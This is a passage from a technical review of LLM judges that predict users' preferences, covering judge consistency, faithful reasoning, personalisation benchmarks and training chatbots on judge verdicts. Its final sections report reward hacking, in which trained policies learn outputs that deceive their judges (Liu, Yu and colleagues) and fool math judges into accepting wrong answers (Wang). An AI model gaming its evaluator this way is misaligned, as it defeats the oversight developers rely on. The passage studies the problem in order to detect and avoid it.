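Many newer models are trained to reason at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Feng and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. It was more consistent at higher levels, though they describe the gain as minor. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically for reasoning, failed to reverse its verdict on 40% of hard pairs, seven percentage points fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The two models' training also differs in other ways.

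Training a small model to reason as a judge gave mixed results. In JudgeLRM, a family of judges trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter version was 21% more consistent than its base model, but the 3-billion-parameter version was 10% less consistent. M-Prometheus, another family of specialised judges built on the same base models, was 35% more consistent at the larger size and 29% more consistent at the smaller. Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM learned biases from its training data.

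More written argument can also make a judge worse. In one test, several copies of a model debated each pair of replies in different roles, such as critic and scientist, before reaching a verdict. With Qwen3-4B, the share of hard pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose from 39% to 65%. Combining verdicts from different models without debate usually gave slightly better results than the best of those models alone.

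Reasoning models have not done much better at predicting individual choices. On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored slightly lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the conversation contains little information about the person, a model has little to base longer reasoning on.

### Whether the stated reasons decide the verdict

Researchers call a judge's written reasoning faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the verdict. Persuasive reasoning can still be unfaithful. In the 2023 example about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed, so the order of the answers probably determined the verdict and GPT-4 gave reasons to fit it.

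The verdict usually follows from the written reasoning. If the judge has just written that the second reply is better, "Second" is by far the most likely next word, which is why Bai and colleagues' labels came out so close to 0 and 1. It is less clear why the judge wrote that the second reply was better. Its earlier arguments may have led to that conclusion, or the model may have favored the second reply from the start and written arguments to match.

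Another part of *Constitutional AI* gives some indirect evidence. Bai and colleagues had a model criticise its own harmful replies and then revise them. In examples they read from their largest model, the criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revised replies were generally less harmful. Skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision gave worse results with small models but made very little difference with large ones. The large models apparently didn't need the written criticisms to make most of the improvements. This tested revising, though, and judging might work differently.

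Strong judges are about as accurate with written reasoning as without it. If GPT-4o's accuracy changes by only one or two points when it stops writing reasons, most of its verdicts probably don't depend on them. But reasoning could also correct some verdicts and spoil a similar number of others, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ten-point difference shows that writing the reasoning does affect many verdicts, though the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined them.

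A researcher can test this more directly by changing one thing and running the judge again:

- **Change the reply.** Suppose the judge says it chose the long Lisbon reply because of the plan for rain. The researcher deletes that plan from the reply. If the judge still chooses the long reply and now praises the restaurants, the plan for rain was not decisive.
- **Change the reasoning.** The researcher replaces the judge's guess that the user is planning ahead with a guess that the user is already out, removes any sentence naming the better reply, and lets the judge finish. If the verdict stays the same, the guess about the user had little influence on it.

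In the second test, a judge could follow inserted text that it would never have written itself, so a changed verdict shows that the reasoning can influence the answer but not that it normally does.

Asking for the explanation after the verdict doesn't help. Wang and colleagues point out that such an explanation depends on the verdict the judge has already given and doesn't reflect the probability it gave to the alternative. They suggest having the judge write a separate explanation for each possible verdict. For the Lisbon question, the judge would write one explanation for preferring the long reply (60%) and one for preferring the brief reply (40%).

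Unfaithful reasoning is a minor problem for a plain baseline, since accuracy depends only on the verdict. It matters more for SynthesizeMe, where a reason that played no part in the verdict can end up in the user's persona.

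## Other tests of general-purpose judges on individual users

Before Ryan and colleagues, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested whether a general-purpose model can predict one person's choices. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, they gave judges a profile of a real person and compared the verdicts with that person's own answers. Other researchers were already using such judges to evaluate personalised chatbots, often without checking that the verdicts matched what users wanted. Later studies gave judges past choices, written criteria or descriptions of a person's style. Scores range from chance level to above 90%, largely because the tests define a correct verdict in different ways.

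### Judging from a demographic profile

Dong and colleagues wrote the prompt that Ryan and colleagues later used for their demographic judge. This judge must give its verdict without reasoning first, then rate its certainty from 1 to 100.

Of the study's four datasets, only PRISM records preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, where guessing would give 50%.

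| Dataset | What the judge had to pick | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Command R+ | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The chatbot reply the user rated higher | 72.8 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 65.6 |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| Empathic Conversations | The essay the person wrote about a news article | 59.1 | 50.7 | 54.1 | 52.9 |
| Personal Reddit | The Reddit post the person wrote | 94.6 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 79.6 |

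The Reddit scores are high largely because the posts contain clues to their authors' age, job or home, rather than because the judge can predict taste. For example, a judge can match a memory of watching a 1990 television series after school to a profile of the right age. The essays were hard because the articles were mostly upsetting and different people wrote similar things about them.

For PRISM, Dong and colleagues used only the replies to a participant's opening message and left out pairs whose ratings differed by 10 points or less. They also removed refusals and any reply written by the judge's own model. On the remaining pairs, GPT-4 picked the reply the participant rated higher 68.5% of the time without a profile, and adding the profile raised this by 4.3 percentage points. (The table with the 68.5% figure is labeled Command R+, but the scores it lists with a profile are GPT-4's.)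 On OpinionQA, the profile added 6 percentage points.

The gain on PRISM probably did not come from information about the user. Dong and colleagues also tested a profile cut down to religion, which they considered one of the less important fields. On OpinionQA, this lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy from about 63% to 59%, close to its score with no profile. On PRISM, GPT-4 got 723 of 995 verdicts right with religion alone and 720 of 991 with the full profile, about 73% both times. Religion is unlikely to contain everything useful in a profile that also covers age, education and country. The 4.3-point gain could come from the wording of the prompt, or partly from chance, since the margin of error on a thousand pairs is almost three points either way. Ryan and colleagues later found that Llama 70B did half a point worse on PRISM with demographic details than without, which is consistent with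 this explanation.

Dong and colleagues mainly proposed keeping only the verdicts that the judge rated as certain, using a threshold of 80. On PRISM, this kept 120 of GPT-4's 991 verdicts. About 90% of those were correct, compared with 70% of the rest. On OpinionQA, it kept 16% of the verdicts, of which 80% were correct. Weaker models' certainty ratings were less useful. GPT-3.5 rated nearly all its OpinionQA verdicts as certain, and 57% of them were correct.

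On PRISM, high certainty ratings seem to have identified easy pairs rather than informative profiles. Given only the user's religion, GPT-4 still rated 92 verdicts as certain, and 88% of them were right. Dong and colleagues attribute this to large differences in quality between the replies, which make the preferred one obvious whoever the user is. If so, keeping only the certain verdicts would drop the pairs where taste matters most. For example, a well-calibrated judge should report low certainty about the two Lisbon replies, and a researcher who discards that verdict learns nothing about whether the judge can predict Marta's choice.

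To compare people with GPT-4, Dong and colleagues showed 30 crowd workers the demographic profiles behind 300 OpinionQA answers, with three workers guessing each answer. Individual workers were right 59.6% of the time and the majority of three 63.3%, which is not clearly better than GPT-4's 62.3%. Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beat the workers on high-certainty answers, 79% to 71%, but those percentages come from 48 and 42 answers, too few to establish a difference. The test covered only survey opinions, and people might be better or worse at guessing which chatbot reply someone prefers.

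### Showing the judge a person's past choices

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the profile with examples of the person's own judgments. The researchers recruited 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Twenty-one judged which reply was more helpful, 21 judged which was more harmless, and ten did both. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task. The researchers drew examples from 40 of these and tested the judges on the other 60.

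Besides the choices, He and colleagues collected two kinds of data on how annotators made them. The interface logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. Annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. Making a choice took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five.

Annotators could choose A, B or neutral, so guessing would give 33% instead of 50%. The judge first predicted whether the annotator had a preference and, if so, then predicted which reply they preferred. A base judge followed the same two steps with no examples and no information about the annotator. It resembles the default judge, except that its prompt asks for a verdict without written reasoning. The scores below are averages over four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier). For the judges with examples, they are also averaged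 over prompts with one, two, four and eight examples.

| What the judge saw of the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and interaction logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past choices, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The annotators' own reasons helped most. SynthesizeMe has a model guess why a user made each choice, whereas here the annotators explained their choices themselves. He and colleagues acknowledge that people can also rationalise after the fact. The interaction logs lowered accuracy with and without the reasons. A click or a pause is only indirectly related to what someone wanted, and the prompts contained raw events. Summaries such as total reading time might have worked better.

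He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight examples with reasons. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. These gains are probably inflated, because they chose this combination from 64 after seeing the results. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three combinations clearly beat their base judge on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

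Much of the base judge's low score comes from how rarely it chooses the neutral option. Annotators chose neutral in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments, but none of the base judges chose it more than 4% of the time. Nearly all of a base judge's correct verdicts must therefore come from pairs where the annotator stated a preference, which implies an accuracy on those pairs of roughly 80% for harmlessness and 70% for helpfulness.

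Some of the gain from examples seems to come from the judge learning that a particular person often has no preference. For one annotator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on harmlessness rose from 18% without examples to an average of 63% with them. One would expect a score as low as 18% if the annotator usually chose neutral and the judge almost never did. For another annotator, whom the model already predicted well, examples lowered its accuracy from 62% to 52%.

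He and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which always predicts the label an annotator uses most often. It would score about 50% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, while all the judges given examples averaged 48% and 51%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended combination scored higher, but the researchers report no separate test of it against the simple method.

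The study by He and colleagues includes the kind of swap that Ryan and colleagues did not report. It scored the verdicts a judge had produced from other annotators' examples against the target annotator's choices on the same pairs. On harmlessness, accuracy was 47.7% with the annotator's own examples and 45.0% with other people's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% and 47.1%. The advantage of using the annotator's own examples on harmlessness was absent with one example and reached four points with eight. Since all the annotators judged conversations from the same dataset, differences in topic are a less likely explanation than they were in the news experiment. The prompts also contained a balanced mix of neutral and other labels where possible, so the judge could not simply count how often someone chose neutral.

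When an annotator's label differed from the majority of the three people who judged the pair, the judge with examples matched the annotator about 36% of the time, slightly more often than the one third expected from picking among the three labels at random. He and colleagues stress that a method predicting the majority label would get all of these cases wrong, but the small margin over chance makes the result weaker evidence than that comparison suggests. Stronger evidence comes from the cases where the judge also departed from the majority. In those, it chose the annotator's label 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

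### Pairs that no user chose between

Some personalisation benchmarks contain no choices made by users. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a model write 30 candidate texts for a user and studied how to select the best one. In an appendix, they tested a judge modelled on SynthesizeMe, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a description of the user in its prompt. The judge compared news headlines two at a time in a knockout tournament, picking the one that better matched the user's way of writing. Its verdicts were correct 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

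But Zhang and He scored verdicts by similarity to the headline each user had actually written, and the users never compared the candidates themselves. A verdict counted as correct if the judge picked the candidate with the higher ROUGE score, which measures how many words and word sequences two texts share. If the user wrote "Storm halts Lisbon trams", the candidate "Storm halts Lisbon flights" shares three of its four words with the original, while "Trams in Lisbon stop because of bad weather" shares two of its eight. The first candidate gets the higher ROUGE score even though it reports something that didn't happen, so a judge that picked the second would be marked wrong.

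The result therefore shows that the small judge could not predict word overlap, but not whether it would have predicted a user's choice. A larger GPT-class judge, which received the user's history and scored each headline separately, did almost as badly by this measure, with a correlation of 0.099 between its scores and ROUGE. Yet it placed the user's real headline among its top five of 30 in 34.7% of cases, about twice as often as chance would. Its scores were therefore somewhat related to the user's writing, though the ROUGE correlation barely showed it.

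Zhang and He conclude that general-purpose models can't capture a user's style from a limited history, and that each user needs a trained reward model. Their reward model selected headlines with higher ROUGE overlap (0.179) than the tournament (0.157) or a random pick (0.155). However, they had trained it on ROUGE scores for that user's texts, the same measure used in the test, while the judge had no such training.

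*Personalized RewardBench*, not to be confused with Ryan and colleagues' similarly named benchmark, uses a list of criteria instead of an original text. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with several points that the asker wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply meant to follow these points and another meant to avoid them, and a judge is correct if it picks the first. For Marta's question, the list might include "can be done without a car" and "leaves time for architecture", and the rejected reply would be a sound plan for the day that ignores both.

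Judges in the main test received neither the list of criteria nor any information about the user, so they worked under the same conditions as the default judge. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, with 72.36% on arts, 75.94% on lifestyle and 75.51% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's profile and the list of criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs have clear answers when the judge is told what the user asked for.

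*Personalized RewardBench* explains that a judge with no information about the user can be right three quarters of the time about personal criteria because many of those criteria overlap with what most people want. For example, one user's list included communication with a supervisor, and most readers would prefer advice to talk to the supervisor over purely technical advice.

The two replies differ in quality and style as well as in their fit to the criteria. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality, but on society questions the chosen replies averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A simple classifier trained on similar pairs, using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen reply 61% to 65% of the time. As the benchmark's designers conclude, this shows that style alone doesn't solve the task. But the classifier's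 accuracy was close to GPT-5.1's, so a judge's score could partly reflect how the replies were written.

### Disagreement between people and the limit on accuracy

No judge can perfectly match people who disagree with each other or change their minds. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three annotators to compare a generic reply with one that a model had adapted to facts about a real user. The annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from strongly preferring the generic reply to strongly preferring the personalised one. Their agreement was limited, with a rank correlation of 0.325 (1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship) and a weighted kappa of 0.310.

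Five LLM judges rated the same pairs. The strongest reached a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, while the open-weight judges had very low correlations. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3. All five judges rated the personalised replies more highly than the human annotators did, who considered these replies no better than the generic ones in 54.6% of cases. Several of the open-weight judges favoured replies that openly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Since you enjoy architecture", but the human ratings hardly depended on such mentions.

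Since the annotators agree with each other at 0.325, a judge at 0.37 might seem to have reached the limit. But agreement between two people is lower than the best score a judge could get, because both people's ratings contain personal variation and a judge's need not. Suppose each rating is the sum of a view the annotators share and an unrelated personal part. If two annotators correlate at r, a judge that predicted the shared view perfectly would have these correlations:

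with one annotator: √r

with the average of three annotators: √(3r / (1 + 2r))

For r = 0.325, the results are about 0.57 and 0.77. This calculation is rough because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, but it suggests that the judges in this study could have done considerably better.

The annotators were also rating replies meant for somebody else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally do the rating, and that averaging the ratings hides real differences between people. Disagreement among the three annotators limits how well a judge can predict their shared opinion, but not how well it could predict Marta's, since she might disagree with all three and still be consistent.

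For one person, the limit depends on how often she would make the same choice again. Suppose Marta has a settled preference on every pair but goes against it with probability e, through haste or inattention. She repeats her choice if she follows her preference both times or goes against it both times, so the probability c of a repeat is:

c = (1 − e)² + e²

If a user's choice departs from her settled preferences with probability e, a judge that knew those preferences would be right with probability 1 − e. If she repeats 80% of her choices, e is about 11%, so the judge's accuracy can't exceed about 89%. If she repeats 70%, the limit is about 82%. The study by He and colleagues didn't test how often users repeat their choices, which they name as a limitation, so it isn't known how much of the gap between 58% and 100% accuracy their judges could have closed.

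Some inconsistency in a user's choices also comes from differences in circumstances. Marta might have chosen the long reply at home that evening, but her different choice would look random to a judge that has only the conversation.

A judge that predicts only the average opinion has a lower maximum accuracy. In the study by He and colleagues, the majority label of the three annotators on each pair matched an individual annotator's label 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness. Those figures exclude pairs with no majority, and each person's own vote counted toward the majority, so a judge that perfectly predicted what other people think would score lower.

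### Why the scores differ

The table compares general-purpose judges across these tests. None had information about the user except the judge in the last row, which had a description of the user's style.

| Test | What makes a verdict correct | Guessing | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | The user rated the reply higher; pairs that five judges found easy removed | 50% | 52–57% |
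| Dong and colleagues, PRISM | The user rated the reply higher; refusals and close ratings removed | 50% | 68.5% |
| He and colleagues | The annotator chose the same label, including neutral | 33% | 45–50% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | A model wrote the reply to meet the user's criteria | 50% | 65–76% |
| Zhang and He | The text shares more words with the user's own | 50% | 49.9% |

The scores in the first two rows differ by more than ten points, although both come from the same PRISM participants. The filtering described earlier probably explains much of the gap, since Dong and colleagues kept easy pairs unless one of the replies was a refusal. The 68.5% score is also just below 71%, the rough upper limit that the published counts imply for Llama 70B before filtering. But the pairs also differ because Dong and colleagues used only opening messages, where the replies came from different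 models and were easier to tell apart.

Results also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by seven points on PRISM, and Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.1 by almost nine on the society questions. These differences are as large as most of the gains researchers have reported from adding information about the user.

A trained method's margin over an untuned judge also depends on what the method has learned about users in general. On Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the trained judge in *P-GenRM* beat its untuned baseline by 15.6 points on the Arena part and 12.7 on the PRISM part, but an ordinary reward model achieved most of these gains without information about individual users.

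An ordinary reward model's advantage doesn't always carry over to other data. *Personalized RewardBench* trained ordinary reward models on Arena choices and tested them on its own reply pairs without user profiles. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 58% to 61%, below all three commercial judges, although a 3-billion-parameter version reached 69% to 71%. A reward model trained on one group's choices is a strong baseline for predicting that group's preferences, but an untuned judge can be a stronger baseline on new questions.

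## Training a chatbot on a judge's verdicts

The tests so far compared a judge's verdicts with choices people had already made. Developers also use verdicts to train chatbots, which is harder for a judge because the chatbot it is judging changes in response to the verdicts. Any mistake that earns a reward therefore becomes more frequent.

### Three ways to turn a verdict into a reward

The judge can label all the preference pairs for a reward model before the policy's training begins, as Bai and colleagues' judge did for their harmless chatbot. The reward model then takes little compute to run. But the policy's replies change as it trains, and the reward model may wrongly score kinds of reply that were not in the labelled pairs.

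The judge can also compare replies while the policy trains. In the simplest setup, the developer keeps one reference reply for each prompt, perhaps from an older chatbot. A new reply gets a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and 0 if not. Scoring eight sampled replies takes eight comparisons, or 16 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. If all eight beat the reference, they all get the same reward, so the policy can't learn which was best.

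The rewards also depend on which reference the policy's replies are compared with. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the replies of 20 chatbots and ranked the chatbots by their win rates against one fixed opponent. The order changed with the opponent, for example between Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. Comparing every chatbot with every other one raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, so relying on one opponent made the overall ranking only modestly worse. The study ranked finished chatbots, but a policy trained against a single reference has the same problem.

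Without a reference, the judge can compare the policy's replies with one another. This suits Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. A reply's reward r is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins within the group. The algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

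Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing every pair of eight replies takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. If the verdicts form a perfect ranking, the best reply wins 7 of 7 and has an advantage of +1.53, the next wins 6 of 7 and has +1.09, and the worst wins none and has −1.53. The average win rate is always 50%, however good the replies are, so the developer needs another measure to tell whether the policy is improving.

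### Verdicts without strength

A win counts the same whether one reply is far better than the other or barely better. In an invented example, a judge scores four replies from 0 to 9 and then compares them in pairs. Replies A, B and C are equally good, and the fourth is poor. The judge can't declare a tie, so it still ranks A above B and B above C.

| Reply | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
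|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +0.58 | 3/3 | +1.34 |
| B | 8 | +0.58 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 8 | +0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 2 | −1.73 | 0/3 | −1.34 |

Training on scores mainly discourages D, while training on win rates also discourages C, even though C is as good as A. These errors roughly cancel out over many prompts if the judge orders equally good replies at random. But if it tends to put the longest one first, the errors add up and the policy learns to write longer replies.

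A tie option would help here. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts would also help, although a chain of thought usually pushes those probabilities close to 0 or 1.

A verdict also doesn't show how much people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that judges pick a winner about as consistently when human annotators disagree as when they agree. In the example of 100 users, 69 prefer the long Lisbon reply, but the judge's verdict is the same as if all 100 did. Training on the 69% instead of the verdict wouldn't help Marta much, because the long reply would still get a higher reward than the brief one, and a policy that has no information about its users would learn to write long replies for everyone.

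### Circular verdicts

Win rates are harder to interpret when the verdicts are circular. Suppose the correct order of four replies is A, B, C, D, so their win rates should be 3/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0/3. If the judge wrongly picks C over A, the verdicts form a cycle in which A, B and C all get 2/3, and the policy learns only to avoid D.

A cycle can also arise without any mistake. A might be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C better than A at following the instructions. If the judge uses a different quality for each comparison, all three verdicts are reasonable. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes test data built this way, some of it with a fourth reply that beats the other three. An ordinary reward model can't reproduce such a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. When there are four replies, it could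 match at most five of the six verdicts. Two models designed to represent cycles first learned which reply beat all the others, at which point they were 75% accurate, and only then began to learn the cycle.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles occur. The judges compared every pair in sets of four replies from the benchmark RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2's verdicts contained a cycle in 5.0% of the sets and DeepSeek-V3.2's in 8.2%. Random verdicts without ties would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets, so the judges were mostly consistent.

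Cycles are probably more common in training. A group of eight replies contains 56 sets of three that could form a cycle, compared with four in a group of four. The replies also come from the same policy and tend to be alike. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare three chatbots at a time, its preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the chatbots were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every case, not far below the 25% that random verdicts would give. Position bias caused some but not all of these inconsistencies.

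Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random errors and remove them before calculating the rewards. They look for a ranking that contradicts as few verdicts as possible, discard those that do contradict it, and reward each reply with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and repeated each training run five times. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the trained model scored 52.9% with this method, 51.6% with ordinary win rates and 48.4% when the judge scored each reply separately. The untrained model scored 49.1%.

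The 1.3-point gain over ordinary win rates is about as large as the variation between runs. Separate scores beat win rates on MT-Bench, so the pairwise format isn't always the better source of rewards. GPT-4.1 graded both benchmarks, and the study has no human ratings of the trained policies.

The results don't settle whether the cycles are errors. Reversing the discarded verdicts instead of dropping them gave 51.0%, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that those verdicts were uncertain rather than consistently wrong. But dropping a verdict might also help when the cycle comes from a real trade-off between honesty and helpfulness, because the verdicts don't fit a single ranking whether the cycle is an error or a trade-off.

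The study also tested several prompts for the judge. The most accurate prompt was right 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. A more cautious prompt was right 76.8% of the time, but it called more ties and produced cycles in 2.3% of sets. Policies trained on ordinary win rates scored 50.6% with the accurate prompt and 51.6% with the cautious one. That difference is within the variation between runs, so the extra accuracy of about nine points brought no visible benefit.

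### Similar judges, very different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between a judge's accuracy and its value for training. The team, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in place of human preferences. This reference judge scored replies from 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its scores. They then trained chatbots on the smaller judges' scores and had the reference judge evaluate the chatbots' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

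Some of the small judges learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning on its scores. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. They multiplied alpha by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

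| Small judge | Agreement | Policies, as scored by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, with reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, with reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, with reasoning but no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, with reasoning but no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

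The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more often than the 4B judge with reasoning, but policies trained on the 14B judge's verdicts did far worse. A developer who chose between these two judges by agreement would have picked the worse one for training.

The policies started from three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. A reasoning judge needed as many GPUs as the policy it was training. By the end, almost all the policies scored close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them. But policies trained by judges without reasoning eventually got lower scores from the reference judge as training went on. Using a larger judge only delayed this fall, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent it.

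When policies were trained on reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read the replies and found that these policies had reached high scores by producing outputs that deceived the judges, including the reference judge. The high scores in the table are therefore not evidence that people would like the replies.

Shorter reasoning also gave worse results. The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score. A version that wrote 200 tokens produced weaker policies, and one that wrote 43 led to more severe reward hacking. The default judge's reasoning in the Lisbon example is about 100 words long, which is between the lengths of those two versions.

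In a smaller experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained 8B judges to choose between two replies and used a reply's win rate within a group of eight as the reward. The fine-tuned judges matched the reference judge's verdict 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. As before, the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, while the reasoning judge led to high scores. Training took about six times as long as with separate scores on the same hardware, so the researchers didn't run larger experiments. The slowdown roughly matches the increase in judge calls. Eight replies need eight separate scores but 28 comparisons, which is 3.5 times as many, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, which is seven times as many.

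The study applies to the default judge only by analogy, because its judges were trained on thousands of examples to match another model, while the default judge is untuned and tries to predict a person's preference. None of the study's judges was personalised. One test came closer to the default by using an untuned Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge, and the policies trained on its verdicts improved very little.

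The successful judges also needed the reference judge's reasoning, not just its scores. A record of Marta's choices doesn't include her reasons.

### From predicting choices to writing replies

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reward models that predict a user's choices better also lead to better replies for that user. Training a separate policy for each person would be too expensive with many users, so the paper instead uses reward-guided decoding, in which one language model writes for everyone and a personalised reward model influences the choice of each token. At every step, the reward model scores the most likely next tokens, the program adds these scores to the language model's own, and the token with the highest total comes next.

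A reward model can be good at comparing finished replies but bad at this task, which requires it to score sentences that have barely begun. Rezk and colleagues first checked how often the combined score was higher for the reply that the user had chosen. On a dataset of summaries, one personalised method predicted 77% of choices by itself, but the combined score was higher for the chosen summary only 50% to 55% of the time. The language model's probabilities alone were higher for the chosen summary 62% to 65% of the time.

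Across methods, the Kendall correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. A Kendall correlation of 0 means two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. Of two reward models, the one that predicts more accurately is also the better guide about 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.08 and about 66% of the time at 0.31.

To test the writing itself, the researchers had the model write a paper's title from its abstract and measured how many words it shared with the author's real title (ROUGE-1). These are some of the results with a 7-billion-parameter language model. LoRE and MPU-Avg are personalised reward models.

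| What guided the writing | Accuracy at predicting choices | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Similar examples from the same author, in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The ordinary reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRE, but the titles were equally close to the real ones. Across all methods, accuracy correlated slightly negatively with word overlap, between −0.11 and −0.15 depending on the size of the language model.

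The ordinary reward model scored titles generated with its guidance higher than unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although guidance had improved the overlap with the real titles by only half a point. A developer who used the same model for guidance and evaluation would have concluded that guidance had improved the titles enormously.

The experiment is weaker evidence about personal taste than its title suggests. Each rejected title came from another author's paper on a similar topic, so a reward model could often find the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing the author's style. The three guided scores are so close to each other, and to the score without guidance, that the rewards may hardly have affected the writing. In that case, the similar scores are little evidence of how much accuracy matters when a reward has a strong influence. Word overlap is also a crude measure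 of quality, as it was for the news headlines in Zhang and He's test.

Rezk and colleagues tested trained reward models rather than prompted judges, and they didn't use reinforcement learning. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that a few points of extra accuracy on preference pairs will give users better replies. With language models of 3 billion parameters or more, putting examples of the user's earlier work in the prompt beat every reward model they tested.

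### How fast and how far policies exploit a judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, October 2026) examined what makes a judge easy to exploit. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and classified the solution as right or wrong. Because each problem has a known answer, Wang could count how often the judge accepted a wrong answer.

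The policies became more convincing to the judges without getting better at mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the same training could work with a better reward. The smaller policy still showed no clear gain.

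The table gives results for the smaller policy. AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The "fooled" share is zero at the start of training and reaches 100% if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

| Judge | AUC | Fooled share late in training | Steps until 30% fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 14 |
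| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 82% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 37% | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 67% | 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 85% | 17 |

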